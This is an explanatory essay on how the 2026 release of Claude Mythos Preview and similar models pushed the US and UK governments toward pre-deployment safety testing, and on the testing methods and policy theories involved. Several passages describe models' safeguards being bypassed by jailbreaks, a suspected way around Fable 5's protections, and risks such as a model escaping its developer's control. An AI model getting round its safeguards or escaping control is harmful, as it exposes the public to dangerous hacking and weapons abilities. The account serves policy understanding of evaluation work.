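# How frontier AI model releases lead governments to adopt pre-deployment safety testing

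## What governments test before an AI model is released, and who does the testing

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late 2026. Their developers test them before release, and since 2023 governments have tested some of them too. In pre-deployment testing, a government or another outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The main test is the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, such as attack a computer network, rather than what it usually does. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because developers cannot take them back.

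Government testing of AI models before release was a specialist activity for some years, but in 2026 it became a presidential concern. Within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with alarming hacking ability, the Trump administration had signed testing agreements with three developers and issued an executive order on the subject.

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, on a scale the company had written itself. The rating means that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also decided when to release the model, and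 did so two days later with stronger protections, which it described in a *Safety overview* (2026).

Government tests use much the same techniques as developers' own tests, but officials choose which dangers to look for. They have no product to sell, and they can draw on secret knowledge of what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. Private evaluation firms fall between developers and governments. Developers can limit these firms' access or choose not to use them at all, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

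### The public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to test their most advanced models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had not yet been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and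 national security experts from across the government who give feedback on its evaluations.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

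The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand information from developers and evaluate models itself.

### One test from beginning to end

Testers first have to choose which models to test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK's AI Security Institute said it looks for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, which it estimates partly from the computing power used in training. The institute conceded that this method could miss dangerous systems. Under the American order, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development passes the NSA's threshold.

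The order then provides for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive a model before the public does, usually to repair their own systems. The period therefore ends with that restricted release, which may come well before the public one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the American and British institutes also had only a limited period of access when they jointly tested o1 in 2024.

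To save time, UK AISI designs its tests and drafts the outline of its report before the model arrives. It has also described three tiers of testing, with surprising results in one tier triggering the next:

- Light: automated tests over many subjects, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Standard: one to two weeks of work by hand, including new ways of attacking the model's protections.
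- Elevated: several weeks of intensive work by outside specialists and, sometimes, trials with human volunteers.

Testing a model that caused concern at every tier could therefore take longer than the American 30-day period. The AI Security Institute called the tiers an ideal it was working towards, and its testing may have become faster since.

UK AISI tries to protect both developers' confidential information and its own test questions. It gives each developer and each pre-release exercise a code name and restricts who may see the work. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the test questions, since a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

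The testers ask for a more dangerous version of the model than the public will get. Safeguards make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, and testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have complied. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version alongside the version meant for release, the means to switch safeguards on and off, and the ability to train the model further on particular tasks. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

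With both versions, testers can find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed and how hard it is to make them fail. In April 2024, the AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on publicly available models could be bypassed with even basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round them.

To test hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a target computer system and connect the model to software tools that let it act over many steps. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or does not. Harder exercises simulate an attack on a whole network in many stages. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these from start to finish. According to the institute's trends report of December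 2025, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

Biological and chemical risks are harder to test, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a weapon and see whether it works, so testers use indirect methods. They put hundreds of questions to the model and have another model grade the answers against criteria that human specialists wrote. Specialists also question the model at length. In "uplift" studies, testers give people a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, then compare those who have the model's help with those who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what officials care about, but they are slow, and UK AISI does not think it practical to run them for every danger.

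The company Scale AI recently developed DualChem with CAISI, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate; the best reached about 67%. Perhaps more worrying, the models mostly answered questions they had themselves classed as potentially dangerous. A government would respond differently to the accuracy results, which concern ability, than to the models' willingness to answer, which concerns safeguards.

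Governments test for different things in different exercises. The joint test of o1 covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). UK AISI also examines whether models can act for long periods without human oversight and whether they can manipulate people's beliefs. The classified benchmark in the 2026 American order covers only hacking.

Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, if possible before release, so that the developer can still make changes. NIST noted that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described specific security improvements they had made after working with the two institutes. UK AISI publishes only selected results and keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to the British trade association techUK (2024).

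UK AISI cannot stop a release, even if its findings are bad. It is not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe because it thinks the science is too young to support such a promise. As late as October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it did not wish to impose requirements on developers. In the United States, section 3(c) of the June order bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. A government can still prepare by warning its own agencies. The American order also provides for officials to help choose the trusted partners and for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

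However, governments may respond to a test result by using other powers, and developers know this when they decide whether to cooperate with a "voluntary" test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

### Four instruments

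The same technical test can rest on quite different legal foundations, and public debate often runs them together.

In May 2026, CAISI signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which the developers promise to give the government early access but face no legal penalty for refusing. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. In August the White House completed the voluntary framework for testing models' hacking powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Congressional Research Service says such a framework could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find a problem.

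A government's access to models can also depend on another government. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister later announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon.

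President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government what their own tests found. This reporting duty did not require officials to test the models themselves. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

A law can require developers to let outside examiners test their models without requiring the examiners' approval for release. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill along these lines, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours. To halt a model, the department would have to show a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or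 of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Preclearance, or licensing, is the strictest of the four because a developer may not release a model until a government approves it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes close to this. MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This makes the bill much milder than a true licence, under which the developer would have to keep waiting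 for approval.

Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This power would not necessarily amount to preclearance either. Its effect would depend largely on whether developers could release a model unless officials objected or had to wait for approval. Under the first rule, officials would have to find the danger in time. Under the second, the developer would bear the cost of every delay. None of these three proposals had become law by mid-November 2026.

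Britain and the United States have based their testing on promises, and governments have often accepted this arrangement until something alarmed them. Three explanations are possible for why governments sometimes begin or expand pre-deployment testing soon after a model shows a new and dangerous ability. The first is that officials change their minds about the danger when they see what the released model can do. The second is that civil servants and researchers had already prepared the plans and offices, and the release only sped up their use. The third is that the response depends on interests and politics, because companies, agencies and elected officials use the alarm to push for whatever form of testing suits them.

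## The view that a striking release changes officials' minds

The Trump administration is a hard test of the idea that a model's ability can change officials' minds. It had opposed AI safety policy very publicly, so in April and May 2026 its officials had to contradict themselves to act on what they had learnt. Axios gave the strongest version of the idea in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), arguing that AI had crossed a threshold no administration could safely ignore, even one that wanted to leave the industry alone.

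### Where the administration started

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". His later alarm was therefore a smaller reversal than the "hand-wringing" remark suggests.

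Other officials took the same view. When the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing centre in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

By early 2026 officials also had strong reasons to discount any warning from Anthropic, because the administration was in a dispute with the company. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump posted that his administration "will not do business with them again!" The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before put on an American firm,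 and Anthropic went to court.

### 7 to 17 April: the announcement and the first meetings

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also published a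 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and test results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card the company had published for a model it did not put on sale.

Some officials had already heard about the model. Anthropic said it had been discussing Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with the government. A source told Reuters that the company had briefed senior officials before the release (*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2026). About a week before the announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC first reported the questioning, and Reuters repeated its account in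 *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of America's largest banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Many of them were already in Washington for a meeting of their industry group, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the financial system as a whole and were not pursuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

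Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on television on 10 April and spoke of "a sense of urgency". The same day, the Bank of Canada and Canada's finance ministry met the country's big banks, with Mythos among the topics, and the Bank of England reportedly planned a similar meeting. American politics alone cannot explain the alarm, because neither Canada nor Britain shared the US government's feud with Anthropic or its record of attacking safety policy.

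On 14 April, Bessent publicly called Mythos "a step function change in abilities", according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). He was arguing that China was not catching up, so the remark sounds more like pride than concern, though people often cite it as evidence of his concern. In a Fox Business interview broadcast the next day, Trump agreed that AI could "probably" undermine confidence in the banks, but thought it might also make them safer. Asked whether the government should have safeguards on the technology, such as a "kill switch", he answered "There should be", Reuters reported in *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026).

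On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House said afterwards that they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

### 21 April to 6 May: from access to testing

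So far officials had mostly discussed who should have access to Mythos and how banks should defend themselves. According to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that an outside group had got into Mythos on the day it was announced, reportedly by guessing its web address. This gave officials a reason to doubt that Anthropic could keep the model contained.

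In April Vance also held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He feared that attackers with such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope. The Wall Street Journal described the call in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, which the site Sarkariforms reposted. TheWrap, in *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, placed it in the same week as Bloomberg's report on the intruders. CNBC described a call that took place before 7 April with somewhat different participants. Vance may have held two calls, or reporters may have dated one call differently.

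In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, held two meetings on the dangers of advanced models. Technology and security companies attended one and their trade groups the other, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The office, headed by Sean Cairncross, was also discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local agencies used them. One source said officials had begun work on the framework before Mythos appeared.

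Meanwhile, the White House wanted to use Mythos itself. Axios reported in *Scoop*, on 29 April 2026, that officials were reviewing draft guidance with companies to let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's label. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos. At about the same time, officials asked Anthropic not to give access to more companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not confirm that request, and told Axios, for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that it was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing others in.

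On Monday 4 May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives, which would examine ways to review new models before their public release. Officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) reported that a White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation".

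On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024. It said it had renegotiated these to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both older partnerships were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer now took part, though its count of five left out Meta.

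The administration was widening the testing that Anthropic had long favoured, even though it still distrusted the company. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just taken over from Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the administration reportedly pushed out after four days because of his ties to the company.

Hassett went furthest on 6 May, when he told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which future models that create vulnerabilities would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, so his comparison suggested preclearance. He also said that the process would probably apply first to Mythos, and that Cairncross was working with Anthropic to have the model "tested left and right", as MeriTalk reported.

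### Who changed position, and what persuaded them

Vance changed his position the most. In Paris he mocked worry about AI safety, but he later urged rival chief executives to "work together" on it. According to the Journal, a White House briefing on what the latest models could do helped to alarm him. That would make him a nearly pure example of an official who changes course after learning what a model can do. But the account of the call comes from people familiar with it, and Vance did not publicly explain why he changed his mind.

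Bessent, who had no comparable speech to take back, took up AI security as a new cause. By late May he was complaining in private that policy was moving too slowly, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. People familiar with the talks told Mueller (2026), for *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, that financial institutions had persuaded him by warning that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which banks use to send each other money. Banks had raised similar worries for years, and Mythos added to the pressure. On this account, when Bessent warned the bankers on 7 April, some of the alarm had originally come from them.

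David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's chief AI adviser until March, is perhaps the most useful witness because he had championed deregulation and long criticised Anthropic. He told listeners to ask whether the company's warnings were a "tactic". In this case, however, he judged the danger to be "more on the real side", as Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. He reasoned that a model that writes better code will also find more bugs, and can then combine several of them into an attack.

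Yet Sacks kept his policy. By early May he was complaining that people treated the new models "like some existential threat". He thought they weren't one, as long as defenders used the same tools to strengthen their systems. Officials can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether the government should test it. The view therefore explains changes in officials' beliefs about what models can do much better than changes in their support for testing.

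Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not change his mind. On 30 April he told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. Wiles had taken a leading role in the government's response, but on 6 May she wrote that American innovators, "not bureaucracy", would drive safe deployment. Trump's position was unclear. He endorsed safeguards in April, then on 21 May postponed signing the order because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

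### The causal chain

The view is right only if a model's ability led to testing through a series of steps. The public record supports some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | On the record | From unnamed sources, or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learnt what Mythos could do | Anthropic's published results; its statement that it was talking to the government | Its briefings of senior officials before 7 April |
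| The knowledge alarmed them | Hassett's remarks of 10 April; the warning to the banks, which he confirmed | Vance's alarm and the briefing behind it; the bankers' influence on Bessent |
| Alarmed officials called in companies and began to manage the model's spread | The meetings with the banks and with Amodei; Cairncross's work on testing Mythos | The National Cyber Director's two meetings; the request not to widen access |
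| They planned a review of future models | Hassett's remarks of 6 May | The working group and the options before it |
| The same alarm produced CAISI's agreements | The agreements | Any causal connection with Mythos |

Hassett is an important source for the claim that alarm turned into a plan for testing, because he spoke under his own name, confirmed the meeting with the banks, and tied the possible order directly to Mythos. Most of the other evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom had reasons to promote or block the order. But Hassett said only "possibly an executive order", and other White House officials were telling reporters that nothing was settled.

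The link from Mythos to the CAISI agreements, the first firm result, is the weakest step in the argument. Reporters made that link largely because of the timing. NIST's announcement did not mention Mythos, and credited the new terms to directives and a plan unrelated to it. The closest it came was Fall's remark that the agreements arrived "at a critical moment". Officials could have rushed through three voluntary agreements in four weeks, but they may also have started the talks well before April.

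The New York Times's sources treated Mythos as the immediate catalyst for the planned order, but they also cited public anxiety about jobs, energy costs, education and mental health, as well as concern in both parties in Congress. Mythos may have been necessary for the order without being sufficient. Sacks had also left his post in March, before the announcement, and Wiles and Bessent had told associates that they planned to take a more active role in AI policy. Because Sacks, an opponent of regulation, left at nearly the same time as the new model appeared, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two events.

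Officials were moved by interest in using the models as well as by fear. An official told Axios for its *Scoop* of 17 April 2026 that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and the Times's sources said the administration was also studying what advanced models could do for the military and the intelligence agencies. A government that wants to use a model for hacking has a reason to examine it early, apart from safety. This still supports the claim that a model's abilities influence governments, but it makes early access weak evidence of concern for safety.

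### What the view predicts

If striking releases change officials' minds, we would expect governments not to change course without one. The American record fits this prediction fairly well. Models were already improving quickly before April 2026, as Britain's AI Security Institute pointed out when it tested Mythos, yet for more than a year the administration did not publicly revise its stance.

Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives a week before the announcement. That timing fits this prediction poorly if "release" means publication, but much better if it means when officials learn of the model. The prediction is harder to check in the second sense, because outsiders rarely know when a developer first briefed the government.

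If the view is right, larger jumps in ability should also lead to stronger measures. Testing this requires measuring the jump separately from the reaction to it. Otherwise any release that alarms officials counts as a large jump, and the prediction cannot be proved wrong. Informed people disagreed about how large a jump Mythos was. Bessent saw a "step function", UK AISI saw a "step up" over earlier models, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would match it within months.

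Axios judged on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, and an administration official named GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside Mythos as a model whose risks the White House had to address. On this view, a second model of equal strength should keep officials worried without provoking a much stronger response, which is roughly what happened in May.

Events in June fit the prediction less well. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class as Mythos but with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later, after the government came to believe that someone had found a way around the safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled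 both models for everyone to comply, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order was the government's harshest step so far, but it did not follow a jump in capability comparable to April's.

The prediction would be better if it considered how much dangerous ability is within reach of people who might misuse it. Fable 5 was no great advance on Mythos, but far more people could use it, and a working jailbreak would have given many of them abilities that Anthropic had limited to a few dozen organisations in April. This version of the prediction explains the June directive. However, *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (Shein, 2026) describes how the planned period of government review shrank from 90 days to 30 between the order that Trump put off in May and the one he signed twelve days later, on 2 June. The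 revised prediction does not explain that change, because the models had not become less capable in the meantime.

### Ability, or the decision to withhold it?

Sceptics reasonably object that the way Mythos was released may have swayed officials more than its capabilities did. Most officials could not test the model in early April, but they could see that Anthropic was refusing to sell its best product. That refusal was a powerful signal in itself, and the secrecy probably made people want the model more. Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. One American official told Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and added that it was succeeding. If these critics are right, a developer could set off a change in policy by staging a release well, whatever its model could do.

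The order of events counts against this view. Anthropic was discussing Mythos's hacking abilities with officials before it announced that it would withhold the model, and the public drama came later. These early discussions are not decisive, since the company may well have told officials of its plans at the same time, but they do show that some officials had more information than a press release.

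People outside Anthropic were also able to check the claims. UK AISI ran its own tests of Mythos and reported a real advance, though its public wording was measured. It said the model could exploit systems with "weak security posture". The NSA was using Mythos by the end of April. Sacks declined to call the warning a stunt, though he had a strong incentive to do so.

Officials worried about GPT-5.5 as well, but we cannot tell whether its ability or the restriction on access caused the worry, because the two went together again. OpenAI consulted the administration before it previewed its most advanced hacking model, and it limited access to that model too. The case would otherwise seem to be a cleaner test, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House.

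The release of Fable 5 shows more clearly whether officials were alarmed by the withholding of a model or by the models' abilities. If withholding had caused the alarm, a general release should have calmed it, because Anthropic was now saying that the model was safe enough to sell. Instead the government intervened more forcefully than before, and the reason it gave was that people might be able to bypass the safeguards and use the abilities they blocked. This is only one case, and the directive also followed a complaint to the White House from Amazon's chief executive, according to the Wall Street Journal. Still, it is the best evidence available that officials were responding to what the models could do.

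Accounts also differ on who decided to withhold the model. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by legal scholars in Notice & Comment, says that Anthropic decided after its own tests found that the model discovered flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. Hassett said on 10 April that the company had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". On either account, the restriction was a response to the model's ability, so it is part of the causal chain rather than a competing explanation.

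The sceptics are right that withholding Mythos affected what officials did next. Because Anthropic had restricted the model to a list, agencies could ask to join it and the White House could ask the company to stop adding to it. Officials also had two months to argue about testing before a model of this class reached the public. If Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale on 7 April, officials would have had little time to prepare for the same ability. Their first response might have been an emergency order limiting who could use the model, like the June directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5.

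## The view that a release speeds up plans already prepared

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI four weeks after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. A government starting from nothing could hardly have moved that quickly, because it would have had to hire people able to test a frontier model, decide what to test for, and agree on terms with companies. CAISI already had the people and the tests, and it had worked under similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Mythos may therefore have sped up work that officials were already equipped to do more than it changed their minds.

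### Proposals that wait for a problem

Political scientists have studied this pattern for forty years. John Kingdon described it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He borrowed from the older "garbage can" model of how universities make decisions. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

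Kingdon turned this into three "streams", which Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain roughly as follows:

- Problems: officials can attend to only a tiny fraction of the troubles that people bring to them, and their attention lurches from one to another.
- Proposals: specialists suggest solutions, then criticise and rework one another's until some become acceptable.
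- Politics: officials have a motive and an opportunity to act, which may come from their own beliefs, the public mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, or a change of government.

Policy changes markedly when the three come together during a policy window, a short period in which officials can adopt an existing proposal.

Preparation matters because attention can shift overnight, while a workable proposal takes a long time to develop. Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that people may need to produce solutions before officials take any interest, since officials often turn to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch.

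Kingdon therefore gave an important role to "policy entrepreneurs". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his line that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He did not think they could create their own opportunities, and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

A window can open because a statistic such as the unemployment rate gets worse, but Kingdon thought that problems often needed a push from a "focusing event". He used the term loosely, to mean a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, narrowed it to sudden, rare events that cause or could cause harm, affect a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time.

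*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field. These events could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to widen or contain the debate.

Mythos fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event rather poorly. The announcement was sudden and the danger was real enough, but senior officials heard about the model before the public did. Anthropic also chose the day of the announcement, and in Birkland's usage the main parties in a field cannot plan a focusing event in advance to gain an advantage.

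Mythos looks more like what Kingdon called a symbol. His example was also a new technology, the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) quotes Kingdon as writing that such symbols act "as reinforcement for something already taking place". People take them up because they already vaguely sense the problem. If Mythos was this kind of symbol, governments should already have been moving toward pre-deployment testing before April 2026.

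Kingdon also thought that officials might dismiss one event as a fluke but would see two close together as a trend. By early May 2026 officials had seen two such events, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly matched Mythos.

### Objections to Kingdon and Birkland

Critics usually complain that Kingdon's theory is too easy to apply. Cairney and Jones point out that a researcher can read a couple of chapters and produce a publishable case study with no hypothesis to test. They examined 41 applications and found that few engaged seriously with wider theory, even though most came from a list that a leading specialist had compiled to show the approach at its best. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) again complained that most scholars apply Kingdon's metaphor without connecting its concepts to their results.

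The theory is hard to apply to AI testing because, after almost any new policy, we can find a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians, and say that the streams met.

Another criticism, from Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2013), is that connecting Kingdon's streams directly to the whole policymaking cycle involves a metaphorical "stretching". His theory explains why AI testing rose on the White House's agenda in 2026 better than it explains the exact terms of the order that Trump signed.

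Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued instead that long periods of stability end in sudden and radical change. In their view, rather than spend years making a proposal acceptable, its supporters can sometimes take it to a body less committed to the existing policy, which can adopt a new one quite fast. The June 2026 order arguably made such a move when it gave the NSA, rather than CAISI, the job of deciding which models count as covered frontier models.

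Birkland once assumed that a focusing event gives officials more information about the causes of a problem and so narrows the argument. He now calls that assumption "mechanistic" and thinks a large event can widen the argument, because each side interprets it to suit its aims. In his view, events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they do not create new policies by themselves. He also concedes that nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

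One of his examples is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, well before any commission had investigated what went wrong. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Another is the response to school shootings. Politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else, but Congress mostly toughened penalties and funded school security, which it had the power to do.

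Baumgartner and Jones found that political support for the American nuclear power industry had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Many people nevertheless believe that the accident ended the industry's growth. Mythos could similarly get the credit for a change that was already well under way before its release.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first testing offices

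No government had an office for testing frontier models when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 or the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. But the idea of testing a model before release already existed, and OpenAI had asked outside specialists to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before the public could use it.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included this practice of having people inside and outside the company test models before release. The companies did not commit to giving their models to a government tester, and the United States had no such tester at the time.

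Britain had started to set up an office by then. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. On 1 and 2 November it held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

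The first two safety institutes date from the same week. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the British taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in London for the summit, announced an American one inside the Commerce Department.

### What Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Its testing clause, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), concerned tests that the companies ran themselves. People often misremember this. Axios at first reported that the government would have run independent tests under the order, and later corrected the article.

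The order told the commerce secretary to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intending to. This was a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be made to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The company had to report three things "on an ongoing basis":

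- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from attack;
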